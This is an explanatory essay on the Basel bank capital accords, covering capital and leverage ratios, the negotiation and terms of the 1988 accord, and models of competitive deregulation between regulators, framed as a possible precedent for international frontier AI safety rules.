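# The Basel capital accords as an escape from competitive deregulation of banks, and as a model for frontier AI safety rules

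## What bank capital is and how national rules can undercut one another

The Basel capital accords are international agreements on the minimum capital banks must have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors based in Basel, Switzerland, issued the first accord in 1988 and has overhauled it twice since. The regulators behind the first accord wanted safer banks, but a country that raised its capital requirement alone risked putting its own banks at a disadvantage. That fear can lead to competitive deregulation, in which countries weaken their rules, or refuse to tighten them, to keep their firms from losing business to firms in laxer countries. Writers on AI policy are interested in the accords because governments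 have a similar worry about safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### A bank's balance sheet

A bank's assets are the things it owns, mainly the loans it has made. It pays for them partly with debt, which is deposits and other borrowing, and partly with its owners' money, called equity. Equity equals assets minus debt, so a bank with 100 of assets and 92 of debt has 8 of equity. A loss on the assets reduces equity first, while the debt stays at 92.

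| | Assets | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| After a loss of 10 | 90 | 92 | −2 |

If the bank loses 5, its shareholders are poorer, but it can still repay everyone. If it loses 10, it owes 92 and has assets worth only 90, so it is insolvent. Uninsured depositors, other lenders, an insurance fund or taxpayers then have to bear the missing 2.

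Press reports often describe capital as money that a bank must "set aside". *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013) traces a good deal of confusion in the policy debate to this phrase. A capital requirement governs where a bank's funds come from, not what the bank does with them. The bank in the example has lent out the 8 along with the other 92. Separate rules require banks to keep cash or other liquid assets on hand.

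### The capital ratio and the leverage ratio

Supervisors set the requirement using two kinds of ratio. One, the leverage ratio, is capital divided by total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. Exposures include promises that do not yet appear on the balance sheet, such as undrawn credit lines. The bank above has no such promises, so its leverage ratio is 8%.

The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. To find risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk and adds up the results. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, lists the American percentages: 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most home mortgages and 100% for most loans to companies. Suppose the example bank has 20 in government bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are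 0 + 20 + 40 = 60. With capital of 8, its capital ratio is 8/60, or 13.3%. If it swaps all its mortgages for company loans, its risk-weighted assets rise to 80 and its capital ratio drops to 10%, while its leverage ratio stays the same.

Each ratio covers for a weakness in the other. A leverage ratio requires the same capital for a safe asset as for a risky one, so a bank subject only to that ratio has reason to choose the risky one, which pays more. A capital ratio addresses this by weighting assets by risk, but the weights can be wrong. The Congressional Research Service recounts that before 2008 banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight, and then lost heavily on them. Risk-weighted assets can also be much smaller than total assets. Admati and colleagues note that at some banks they came to as little as a tenth of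 the total. At such a bank, a capital ratio of 8% means capital equal to 0.8% of total assets.

What counts as capital matters as much as the percentage. The strictest definition is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which consists mostly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Looser definitions also include certain kinds of long-term debt that rank behind deposits. American banks must have CET1 of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and total capital (the loosest definition) of at least 8%, plus further buffers. A bank that falls below a minimum stays open at first, but it cannot pay dividends, its growth is restricted, and it has 45 days to give its supervisor a plan for rebuilding its capital.

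### Why banks want less capital than society would choose

Admati and colleagues cite research that found equity made up over half of the total value of American banks in 1840, and that links the later decline to the growth of the government safety net. Just before the 2008 crisis, equity at several banks was only two or three percent of assets.

Deposit insurance is one part of that net. Insured depositors get their money back up to a limit even if the bank fails, so they have little reason to demand a higher interest rate from a bank with thin capital. A large bank's other lenders also accept lower rates because they expect the government to rescue it, and they don't fully believe promises that there will be no more bailouts. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, describes how this protection encourages banks to lend to risky borrowers at high interest rates,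 because the bank keeps the return if the loan is repaid and society bears much of the loss if it is not.

Tax rules also encourage banks to fund themselves with debt rather than equity, because in most countries a company can deduct the interest on its debt from its taxable profit, but not the dividends on its shares.

A bank's losses can also spread to people outside the bank. The bank that lost 5 has 3 of equity left against 95 of assets. To get back to a ratio of 8% without new equity, it would have to sell or run down 57.5 of those assets, leaving 37.5. If several banks do this together, prices fall, other owners of the same assets take losses, and firms with no connection to the original mistake cannot borrow. The main case for a legal minimum is that shareholders don't weigh those costs when deciding how much equity the bank should have.

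Bankers reply that equity is expensive. *Large Bank Capital and International Competitiveness*, a post from the Financial Services Forum, the lobby group of the largest American banks, makes the usual comparison that depositors receive one to two percent a year while shareholders expect closer to ten. Admati and colleagues answer that the return shareholders expect falls as a bank adds equity. Shareholders want a high return because a small amount of equity absorbs every change in the value of the bank's assets. If the bank doubles its equity, each dollar of equity absorbs half as much. In their example, a bank with 10% equity pays 15% on equity and 5% on debt, an average of 6%. With 20% equity, its shareholders would accept 10%, and the average would still be 6%.

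The reasoning comes from a 1958 theorem of the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller. The theorem holds only where there are no taxes, subsidies or other frictions, and banks have all of these. Admati and colleagues accept that a bank with more equity loses tax relief and some of its subsidy from guarantees, but they deny that this is a cost to society, since the public was paying for both. Central banks tend to be more cautious. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee held in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that equity costs more than deposits even after the fall in risk, so higher requirements make credit somewhat more expensive, though it thought the gap had probably narrowed. Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated in 2018 that banks would pay at least four cents to reduce their required capital by a dollar, which is some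 evidence that banks find the requirements costly.

The social cost of equity therefore remains in dispute. But competition between banks depends on the private cost, which few people think is zero.

### How the bank with the laxer rule wins the loan

Two banks from different countries offer to lend the same company 100 for a year. Both pay 5% on debt and 15% on equity, and the loan has a risk weight of 100%. Bank A's regulator requires 4% capital and Bank B's requires 8%. The funding costs are:

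- Bank A: (96 × 5%) + (4 × 15%) = 4.80 + 0.60 = 5.40
- Bank B: (92 × 5%) + (8 × 15%) = 4.60 + 1.20 = 5.80

Ignoring staff costs and expected defaults, which are the same for both banks, Bank A can make a profit charging 5.6%, a rate at which Bank B would lose money. The gap between their funding costs is the difference between the two capital requirements multiplied by the difference between the cost of equity and the cost of debt: (8% − 4%) × (15% − 5%) = 0.40 percentage points, or 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

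Forty basis points is on the high side, because the calculation ignores the lower risk that Bank B's shareholders bear when the bank has more capital. If they accept a 12.5% return as a result, the gap shrinks to 20 basis points. If they accept 10%, as the theorem implies, it disappears. *An Analysis of the Impact of “Substantially Heightened” Capital Requirements* (Kashyap, Stein and Hanson, 2010) starts from the tax advantage of debt and estimates that each extra percentage point of required capital adds 2.5 to 3.5 basis points to loan rates. On that estimate, the four-point difference between Bank A and Bank B would add 10 to 14 basis points.

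A borrower would hardly notice such a difference, but a bank might not survive it. Kashyap and colleagues argue that a bank whose funding costs just 20 basis points more than its rivals' may lose most of its business, because in many kinds of lending cheap funding is nearly the only advantage a bank can have. A carmaker that pays more for finance can still compete on engineering or brand. A banking association paid for the research, which is a reason for some care, although the industry is unlikely to have wanted the finding that borrowers would pay so little extra.

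They also looked for signs of this pressure in American data. When changes in the law let banks open branches in new areas, competition increased, and banks responded by operating with significantly less equity. The best-capitalised banks in each market reduced theirs the most. These banks were free to choose how much equity to cut, so the evidence does not show that regulators give way to competition in the same way, but it does suggest that banks will ask them for lower capital requirements.

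Bank B's regulator has kept the bank safe with a strict rule, but the loan has gone to a foreign bank with half the capital. Oatley says that strict national rules produce safer banks and less domestic banking business. Cutting the requirement to 4% would bring the business back fairly soon, but it would also raise the chance of a banking crisis at some unknown date, perhaps under another regulator. Bank A's regulator, meanwhile, may well think 8% is right and still not want to adopt it first. A common minimum of 8% would remove the difference between the two countries' rules. Bankers and regulators call this a level playing field, meaning that competing banks from different countries face equally demanding rules.

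The example leaves out two complications. First, equity may be cheaper in one country than in another, in which case equal rules do not produce equal costs. The New York Fed economists Zimmer and McCauley compared capital costs in six countries in *Bank cost of capital and international competition* (1990). They thought such differences may have hurt American banks in their home market, where foreign banks were taking a growing share of corporate loans. Second, the rival with less capital need not be a bank. Kashyap and colleagues worried most about lending that moves to investment funds and other firms that are outside bank regulation and so are not covered by an agreement among bank supervisors.

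### The Basel Committee

The common minimum came from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of leading industrial countries, set up at the end of 1974. They were responding to the failures that year of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States. Goodhart, in a 2011 history of the Committee's early years, finds that the governors were thinking mainly of Herstatt, the turmoil it had caused in the currency markets and whether international capital flows could last. The supervisors first met in February 1975. By the Committee's own account, one of their early aims was that no bank should escape supervision by operating abroad. Their first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for foreign branches and subsidiaries between home and host authorities. Capital became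 their main subject only in the 1980s. The Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

The Basel Committee has little formal power. Under its *Charter*, it decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to put its standards into their own national rules by an agreed date. The standards are minimums, so a country may be stricter. Since 2012 members have reviewed one another's rules and published the results, but the Committee cannot fine a country or overrule its parliament.

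National authorities therefore have to put an accord into effect. *The Basle Committee's Proposals for Revised Capital Standards* (Cornford, 2000) records that some countries had to change their laws to apply the 1988 accord, while in others supervisors could issue binding guidelines. By 1999 more than 100 countries were using it, most of which had no seat on the Committee. In the United States, Congress requires banks to meet capital standards and leaves most of the detail to three federal regulators, who generally follow the Basel texts but sometimes depart from them. In practice, national authorities also decide the timing. The last part of the third accord, whose text was completed in 2017, is due to take effect in Britain on 1 January 2027. *Just get it done* (Esho, 2025), by the Committee's Secretary General, still described full and consistent implementation of that accord as the Committee's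 top priority.

The three accords are:

- July 1988, Basel I: capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.
- June 2004, Basel II: finer risk weights, and required capital based partly on banks' own estimates of their risks.
- December 2010, Basel III: more and better capital and a leverage ratio, with a limit on the use of banks' own models added in 2017.

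## How the 1988 accord was negotiated and what it required

The first papers that members of the Basel Committee exchanged described national rules on bank solvency that had little in common. Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, records that continental European countries tended to require a ratio based on risk-weighted assets, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio. West Germany did not accept subordinated debt, which is long-term debt that ranks behind deposits, as capital, but Luxembourg did, up to a limit of 50%. The Committee discussed these differences without trying to decide whose practice was best. The push for a common rule came in the 1980s, from a debt crisis in Latin America and the argument it set off in the US Congress.

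### The debt crisis and the American law of 1983

Large banks expanded abroad in the 1970s, but their capital did not keep up. *Banking on the public* (Blom 2011), a University of Amsterdam thesis based partly on interviews with officials, finds that supervisors saw capital ratios falling but in most cases only asked banks to report them. In 1982, several Latin American governments could no longer service their foreign loans. Western banks had lent them so much that a general default could have bankrupted some of the largest.

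The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to the debtor countries so they could keep paying the banks. This required a larger American contribution to the IMF, and therefore a vote in Congress, where many members saw the plan as a bailout. The chairman of the House Banking Committee remarked in December 1982 that, with millions out of work, rescuing "adventurous U.S. bankers" might not be popular. Congress eventually approved the money in return for stricter bank regulation.

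Regulators were reluctant to raise capital requirements. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that higher capital charges would put American banks at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The banking agencies offered a five-point plan that called for more analysis and disclosure but set no minimum, and bankers opposed even that. Bankers also successfully challenged the regulators' legal power to set capital levels. In Blom's account, that victory pushed Congress towards a strict law.

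The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 provided for a capital standard for all American banks. To address concerns about competitiveness, it also directed the Federal Reserve to seek agreement with other countries on a minimum standard. American banks could now expect a stricter rule at home whatever foreign regulators did.

Western bankers worried most about their Japanese competitors, whose success many people attributed partly to lenient supervision. Japan's response to the debt crisis added to this suspicion, because the government changed the tax code to let banks deduct a portion of their loan losses, so taxpayers bore some of the cost.

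### Slow progress in Basel, 1984 to 1986

Volcker presented his plans to the Committee in March 1984. An insider later told the political scientist Ethan Kapstein that members greeted them "with a yawn". Blom suggests they remembered earlier work on the subject, which had produced a definition of capital with six tiers and seven risk categories. That scheme accommodated all the members' existing practices and so changed none of them. Seven of the Committee's twelve countries also belonged to the European Community, which was working on its own solvency ratio.

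The American initiative changed the Committee. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, shows from central bank archives that the Committee received a new mandate in 1984 to work on bringing capital rules closer together. Its chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, gained the right to make recommendations that some members did not support. The central bank governors pushed hard for this work, but Japan, France and Germany opposed it, and the Committee had no power to impose a rule on them.

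The Basel Committee could still publish advice, and in March 1986 it issued a report on off-balance-sheet business, such as guarantees and undrawn credit lines. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, points out that the report was only meant to encourage supervisors to act alike, and that they were free to ignore it. Quoting a then-recent book by Richard Dale, Lichtenstein says such freedom can lead to "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation".

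In January 1986, two months before that report, American regulators had proposed an extra capital requirement based on risk-weighted assets, without waiting for other countries. The Federal Reserve had refined a similar measure in 1956, according to Alfriend (1988), an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The banks objected that the 1986 proposals would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors who faced no such requirement. Lichtenstein presents the agreement with Britain, which came a year later, as the regulators' response to that complaint.

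### The American and British agreement of January 1987

The Bank of England was the obvious partner because it supervised London, where American banks had their largest European presence, and already measured capital against risk-weighted assets. Blom writes that the two sides talked quietly through 1986. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), which announced the result on 8 January, mentions discussions over the previous three months.

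The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) proposed that both countries measure a bank's "primary capital", meaning funds that can absorb losses while the bank keeps operating. Shares, retained profits and general reserves against losses would count without limit. Certain preferred shares and perpetual debts could also count, up to half the total of the unlimited items. A bank would divide its primary capital by its assets, with each asset weighted at 0, 10, 25, 50 or 100%. Company loans had a weight of 100%, and so did ordinary home mortgages, because the proposal listed no lower weight for them.

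The agreement did not yet set a minimum ratio. In their press release, the three federal bank regulators said only that the authorities would establish one (Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board, 1987).

Once set, the minimum was to "apply to all banks in both countries". In its notice, the Bank of England made no explicit threat to foreigners and expressed the hope that Japan and the rest of the G10 would follow. But Blom reports that the agreement carried a threat, not always a subtle one, to close London and New York to banks from countries with different standards. These were the two leading financial centres, and a large international bank could hardly stay out of both. The definition of capital was particularly awkward for Japan, whose banks had very large unrealised gains on long-term investments (increases in the value of assets they had not sold). Under the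 agreed text, such gains might not qualify as primary capital.

The threat had limits. According to Lichtenstein, the American agencies published draft rules to carry out the agreement but put off final action until more countries had joined. They seem to have been reluctant to bind their own banks while the main foreign competitors remained outside.

### Japan's concession

Japanese banks traditionally held large amounts of company shares and recorded them at the price they had paid. By the 1980s many of these shares were worth far more. According to Blom, the Japanese authorities began designing a capital standard early in the decade, hoping to avoid friction with other G10 countries. They let banks count 70% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, so that Japanese capital ratios could resemble foreign ones without the banks raising any money.

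After the United States and Britain reached their agreement in January 1987, several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the American market had their licences delayed. American and British policymakers also made public statements to press Japan to join them. The Japanese Ministry of Finance joined the negotiations, although it did not believe that its banks needed more capital. Its main aim was to let them keep counting 70% of their unrealised gains on securities as capital. The Americans and especially the British objected, because their own accounting rules did not let banks count such gains. The issue mattered so much to Japanese banks that their association petitioned the Federal Reserve directly.

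The three countries settled on 45% and reached a joint agreement by September 1987. A bank that paid 10 for shares now worth 50 has an unrealised gain of 40, which would have added 28 to its capital under the old Japanese rule and adds 18 under the compromise. The final accord states this as a discount of 55%, and justifies it on the grounds that share prices can fall and that the bank would owe tax if it sold. Those are good reasons for a discount, but the specific figure of 55% was negotiated. After the stock market boom of the 1980s, 45% of their gains was enough for Japanese banks to reach 8%, the minimum then emerging in Basel.

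### The December 1987 proposal and the final text

The Committee had decided in January 1987 to negotiate an accord of its own, with the American and British agreement as its starting point. Its smaller members had little say until the three largest financial powers had finished. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that this approach could make countries less willing to cooperate in the long run.

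By autumn the outline was more or less fixed, and the remaining argument was mostly about what to count as capital. The Germans wanted a strict definition. The French wanted to include loan-loss reserves, which their banks had built up after the Latin American crisis. The negotiators agreed on two tiers, a strictly defined first tier and a second that could include most of the items that particular countries cared about.

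The Federal Reserve's *Agencies will seek public comment on a proposed framework for risk-based capital* (1987), dated 10 December, describes a joint proposal by twelve countries, made up of the G10's eleven members plus Luxembourg. Banks and supervisors elsewhere could then comment. In July 1988, the Basle Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices' *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence* reported that the 8% minimum and the timetable were unchanged. The definition of capital was also unchanged, except that it now explicitly mentioned one type of preferred share in the first tier. The Committee called this a clarification, but Blom lists it among the larger revisions and says the United States had championed it.

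The biggest change from the consultative paper concerned loans to foreign governments and banks. The paper had offered a choice between treating all foreign countries alike and picking out a group with high credit standing. Banking associations overwhelmingly preferred a group. European Community members also had reason to dislike a simple split between domestic and foreign borrowers, because they had committed themselves to treating claims on one another's governments and banks equally. The Committee therefore gave lower weights to members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which were mostly rich countries, and to a few others with special lending arrangements with the IMF. It conceded that the line was "arbitrary". Turkey was an OECD member in 1988 and South Korea was not, so a dollar loan to the Turkish government needed no capital while the same loan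 to the South Korean government needed the full 8%. None of the countries excluded from the lower weights had taken part in the negotiations.

The G10 central bank governors endorsed the final text, and the Committee released it in July 1988.

### What counted as capital

The accord, published as the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), is fewer than thirty pages long. (Basle is an older English spelling of Basel.) It required international banks to have total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, and at least half of that capital had to be tier 1.

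Tier 1, or core capital, consisted of ordinary shares, reserves shown in the published accounts, and perpetual preferred shares on which a missed dividend is lost for good. Banks had to subtract goodwill, the amount by which the price paid for another business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. The definition was somewhat looser than today's CET1, which leaves out preferred shares.

Tier 2, or supplementary capital, could not count for more than tier 1. It had five components:

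- hidden reserves, which some countries let banks build up from past profits without showing them in the accounts
- revaluation reserves, including 45% of unrealised gains on shares
- general reserves against loan losses that the bank has not yet identified
- hybrid instruments, which have features of both shares and debt
- subordinated debt with an original term of more than five years, up to half the amount of tier 1

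Every item on this list had supporters, and each national authority could decide which of the five to allow. The text's examples of hybrids are long-term preferred shares in Canada, *titres participatifs* in France, *Genussscheine* in Germany, perpetual debt in Britain and mandatory convertible debt in the United States. One unnamed member still thought that only core capital should count and said it would keep arguing for this. Given the positions in the earlier talks, that member was probably West Germany.

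Committee members could not agree on how to tell a general loan-loss reserve, which is available for any future loss, from one that really covers loans already going bad. They gave themselves until the end of 1990 to find a definition. If they failed, the general reserves a bank could count as capital would be limited to 1.25% of its risk-weighted assets, or temporarily 2% in exceptional cases. The Committee issued the more precise definition in November 1991. The 1988 accord also did not require banks to subtract their holdings of other banks' shares and debt from their own capital. Some members saw a danger in banks supplying one another's capital, because a loss at one bank would then reduce the capital of the next. The majority worried that a general deduction would hinder desirable changes in the structure of national banking systems, so the Committee left the choice to each country.

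### The risk weights

The Committee preferred a risk-weighted ratio to a plain ratio of capital to assets, which it called a gearing ratio. It thought weights gave a fairer comparison between countries with different kinds of banks, made it easier to include off-balance-sheet business, and did not discourage banks from holding safe, liquid assets. It kept the weights few and admitted that they involved broad-brush judgements. The main ones were:

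| Weight | Assets |
|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; loans to OECD governments and central banks; loans to other governments in their own currency, if the bank funds them in that currency |
| 20% | Loans to OECD banks; loans of up to a year to other banks; loans to the main multilateral development banks |
| 50% | Loans fully secured by a mortgage on a home |
| 100% | Loans to companies; foreign-currency loans to governments outside the OECD; loans of more than a year to banks outside the OECD; buildings and equipment |

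National authorities could apply a fifth weight, 10%, to some government and public-sector debt. Government bonds carried the same weights as loans to governments, because buying a bond is a way of lending.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with all its government and bank borrowers in OECD countries.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
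| Loans to other banks | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Company loans | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 49 |

The bank needs total capital of 8% × 49 = 3.92. At least half of that, 1.96, must be tier 1. Subordinated debt can provide up to 0.98 of the rest, and general loan-loss reserves can provide up to about 0.61 under the fallback limit. So a bank could meet the 8% standard with less than 2 of core capital for every 100 of assets.

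The weights had also become more generous during the negotiations. Under the American and British scheme of January 1987, the same bank would have had risk-weighted assets of 70, assuming that its bonds were domestic with more than a year to run and its loans to other banks had less than a year to run. The accord's total was 21 lower, and its lower mortgage weight accounts for 15 of that. The Committee justified the 50% mortgage weight by the very low losses on home loans in most countries. After the consultation it extended the weight to loans on rented homes as well as owner-occupied ones, because some members had relatively few owner-occupiers.

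### Off-balance-sheet business

A bank that guarantees a company's debt takes much the same risk as one that lends the company money, but no loan appears on its balance sheet. The accord required banks to multiply the amount of such a promise by a conversion factor, which gave an equivalent loan amount, and then apply the customer's risk weight. The factor was 100% for guarantees of debt, 50% for promises that depend on a particular transaction, such as performance bonds, and 20% for short-term trade credits backed by the goods in transit. For credit lines, it was 50% if the original term was longer than a year, and zero if the term was a year or less or if the bank could cancel the line at any time.

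If the example bank offers a company a two-year credit line of 10, the loan equivalent is 10 × 50% = 5, which is weighted at 100% because the borrower is a company. Risk-weighted assets rise from 49 to 54, and required capital from 3.92 to 4.32. If the line lasts 364 days instead, required capital stays at 3.92. The January 1987 scheme would have applied a factor of 10% to the shorter line, but the Committee lowered the factor to zero because it considered the risk generally low.

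Swaps and other contracts on interest rates and currencies needed separate treatment, since a bank whose counterparty fails loses only the cost of replacing the contract, not its full face value. Most members favoured calculating a loan equivalent by adding the current replacement cost to a small allowance for how far it might rise. For contracts with more than a year to run, the allowance was 0.5% of face value for interest rate contracts and 5% for currency contracts. The loan equivalent was then multiplied by the counterparty's risk weight, which could not normally exceed 50%. A five-year interest rate swap with a company that had a face value of 100 and a replacement cost of 2 therefore had a loan equivalent of 2.5, a risk-weighted amount of 1.25 and a capital requirement of 0.10. A few supervisors thought this method too elaborate compared with the rest of the scheme, so national authorities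 could choose a simpler one based only on face value and maturity.

All these calculations dealt with the risk that a borrower or counterparty would not pay. The accord set no common capital requirement for losses from changes in interest rates or share prices, or for lending too much to one customer. The Committee warned that a capital ratio on its own could be a misleading guide to a bank's strength.

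### The timetable and national discretion

Banks had about four and a half years to comply. There was no minimum at first, but banks below the standard were not supposed to let their capital fall any further. The interim minimum at the end of 1990 was 7.25%. The definitions of capital were also looser until the end of 1992. Banks could count some tier 2 items towards the core requirement and did not have to deduct goodwill, and national authorities could let them use subordinated debt without limit. At the end of 1990, a bank could meet the interim standard with genuine tier 1 capital of about 3.25%.

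The accord set a minimum capital ratio for internationally active banks, measured across the whole group, including its financial subsidiaries. Countries could also apply it to domestic banks, and could make many smaller choices about risk weights, tier 2 items and methods. The Committee expected the differences in weights to have a negligible effect on overall ratios. The Federal Reserve (1992) later called acceptance of national differences in capital instruments and accounting a fundamental premise of the accord, and twelve countries probably would not have signed without it. But two banks that each reported 8% could still differ in their ability to absorb losses.

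### How the accord spread without a treaty

Each country chose its own legal means of adopting the accord, and none ratified it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve adopted the standard on 15 March 1989, according to Caesar's *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform*, and the federal agencies applied it to all American banks, not just the international ones. *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, a regulators' summary, dates the other federal agencies' final rules to 1989 as well. The European Community was drafting its own solvency ratio for all banks and other credit institutions, and stayed in close contact with the Basel Committee to keep the two standards consistent. In September 1993 the Committee announced that all G10 banks with material international business were meeting the minimum.

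The Committee wanted other countries to adopt the accord, and sent the text to supervisors around the world. Drach describes the network it already had for this, which consisted of international conferences of bank supervisors, held since 1979, and regional groups for offshore centres, the Gulf, Latin America and the Caribbean, and parts of Asia and the Pacific. Cooke had helped to set up several of the regional groups. Early in 1988 the Dutch delegate told his colleagues that the next conference, in Tokyo that October, would be an ideal opportunity to win endorsement from countries outside the G10. These conferences usually drew delegates from about a hundred countries.

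Endorsement at a conference did not oblige any country to change its laws, but many adopted the standard. Cornford counts more than 100 by 1999, including many with no large international banks. The Basel Committee, in its own history, claims only that virtually all countries with active international banks introduced it. Adoption could help banks that wanted to do business abroad. By 1992 the Federal Reserve wanted foreign banks' capital ratios to be equivalent, though not necessarily identical, to those it required of American banks, and a bank could show this more easily if its home country already used the Basel definitions. Adoption also did not force banks outside the OECD to hold capital against ordinary lending to their own governments, because loans in a government's own currency had a zero weight if the bank had funded them in that currency.

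## Why regulators agreed: shared protection or pressure from strong states

Japan's Ministry of Finance accepted a capital standard that it did not think its banks needed. France and West Germany accepted it too, after opposing the Committee's early work on common rules. Scholars disagree about why. Some argue that every regulator faced the same problem and that a common minimum solved it for all of them. Others argue that the United States had a political problem at home and used its financial power to make Japan bear part of the cost of solving it.

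### The regulator's dilemma

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein set out the first view soon after the accord, in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (1989). In his account, new instruments and practices that banks had developed since the early 1970s had left national regulations largely ineffective at monitoring whether a global bank was sound. Regulators wanted their banks to be both safe and competitive. No country could achieve both aims through its own rules, but an agreement between countries might.

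The danger of contagion strengthens this argument. Banks lend heavily to one another, so the failure of a thinly capitalised bank in one country can hurt well-capitalised banks elsewhere. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) covers countries that report to the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel institution that serves central banks. Claims on other banks averaged about 58% of total bank assets in these countries between 1983 and 1997. An American regulator therefore had reason to care how much capital Japanese banks held, even if no American bank had ever lost lending business to a Japanese one. Banks had a similar interest in the soundness of the banks they dealt with, according to an off-the-record interview that Blom cites.

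The Basel Committee describes its work in much the same way. The stated aims of the 1988 accord were a sounder international banking system and less competitive inequality between international banks. Under the Committee's present Charter, its purpose is financial stability, and members undertake to promote global stability and not just their national interests. But these statements are weak evidence of why regulators agreed in 1988, because a committee that works by consensus would be unlikely to say that its strongest members had imposed its best-known agreement on the rest.

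Regulators still face this dilemma. Christie (2025), in *Basel Under Siege*, describes European banks asking the European Union to go slowly on the latest rules for fear of American deregulation, while American banks ask for relief so that European banks do not outdo them. The same rule cannot put both groups at a disadvantage to each other, and Christie suggests that bankers will always find a case for less capital. A regulator may find it hard to tell a real competitive threat from lobbying, and can feel pressure from either.

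In *Architects of stability* (2006), published the year before the financial crisis began, Kapstein called what the supervisors had achieved together undeniable and even unexpected, but unfinished. Large banks had passed some of their risks to other firms and to households, and nobody yet knew how much loss those firms and households could absorb.

Blom instead criticises Kapstein for paying too little attention to the conflicting interests of banks and of supervisors. Regulators in all the main financial centres faced the dilemma both in 1984, when the Committee showed little interest in Volcker's plans, and in 1987, when they agreed, so something else must explain the change.

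### A model of competing regulators

Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez formally modeled the dilemma in a working paper, *Competition Among Regulators* (2001), and a journal article, *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (2006). Each regulator in the model cares about the stability of its own banking system and the profits of its own banks. A stricter rule at home makes foreign countries a little safer, because their banks deal with sounder partners, but it also lets foreign banks win business from home banks. The regulator ignores the first effect, because it benefits foreigners, and gives too much weight to the second, because it counts the loss to its own banks but not the gain to foreign ones. Both errors lead to laxer rules than the countries would choose together.

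A few lines of algebra, much simpler than the published model, show how this works. Let *k* be a country's capital requirement in percent and *k\** the other country's. Suppose the regulator values the outcome at:

*ak* + *bk\** − *k*²/2 − *d*(*k* − *k\**)

Here *a* is the value of safer banks at home and *b* is the value of safer banks abroad. The burden on the country's banks is *k*²/2, which grows faster as the requirement rises. The last term is lost business, where *d* is the loss for each point by which the home requirement exceeds the foreign one.

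A regulator acting alone takes *k\** as given and raises *k* to *a* − *d*, the point beyond which another increase would do more harm than good. Two identical regulators who want the highest combined value choose *k* = *a* + *b*. Here *d* drops out because one country's lost business is the other's gain, and *b* is added because each regulator now counts the benefit to its neighbour. If *a* is 6 and *b* and *d* are both 2, regulators choose 4% when acting alone and 8% when acting together.

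The more two countries' banks deal and compete with each other, the larger *b* and *d* are likely to be, and the wider the gap between the two answers. Marquez and Dell'Ariccia reach the same conclusion in their full model, where the benefits of a central regulator increase with financial integration. But a central regulator is less flexible because one standard has to suit every country, so it works best for countries whose banks need similar rules.

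The model also applies to the American and British agreement of January 1987, which was a partial union. Dell'Ariccia (2016), in *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union*, explains that such a union reduces outsiders' incentive to join. When its members tighten their rules, outsiders get much of the benefit without joining, and their banks compete against rivals with higher costs. Dell'Ariccia concludes that a partial union will not necessarily attract more members. By this reasoning, Japan should have been content to stay out while Britain and the United States raised their requirements. Japan joined within eight months, so the model omits some of its reasons for joining.

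In theory, competition between regulators can also strengthen rules. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, note that several countries have set requirements above the Basel III minimum, which would be unexpected in a race to the bottom. In their model, banks differ in quality, and a higher requirement improves the average quality of banks in the country that imposes it. It also moves risk onto foreign taxpayers and reduces the total supply of credit. Because each government ignores these harms to its neighbours, the result can be a race to the top, in which governments acting separately set higher standards than they would together. Which model fits depends on how much regulators care about their own banks' profits compared with the interests of taxpayers and borrowers. In the 1980s the Federal Reserve was warning Congress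 about the competitive position of American banks, which seems closer to Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's assumptions.

### A two-regulator game

Now suppose each country can choose only a strict rule of 8% or a lax rule of 4%. With the same numbers as before, the formula gives each country 32 if both are strict and 24 if both are lax. If only one is strict, it gets 16 and the other gets 40. These values are evenly spaced, so we can replace them with the numbers 1 to 4. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

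| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

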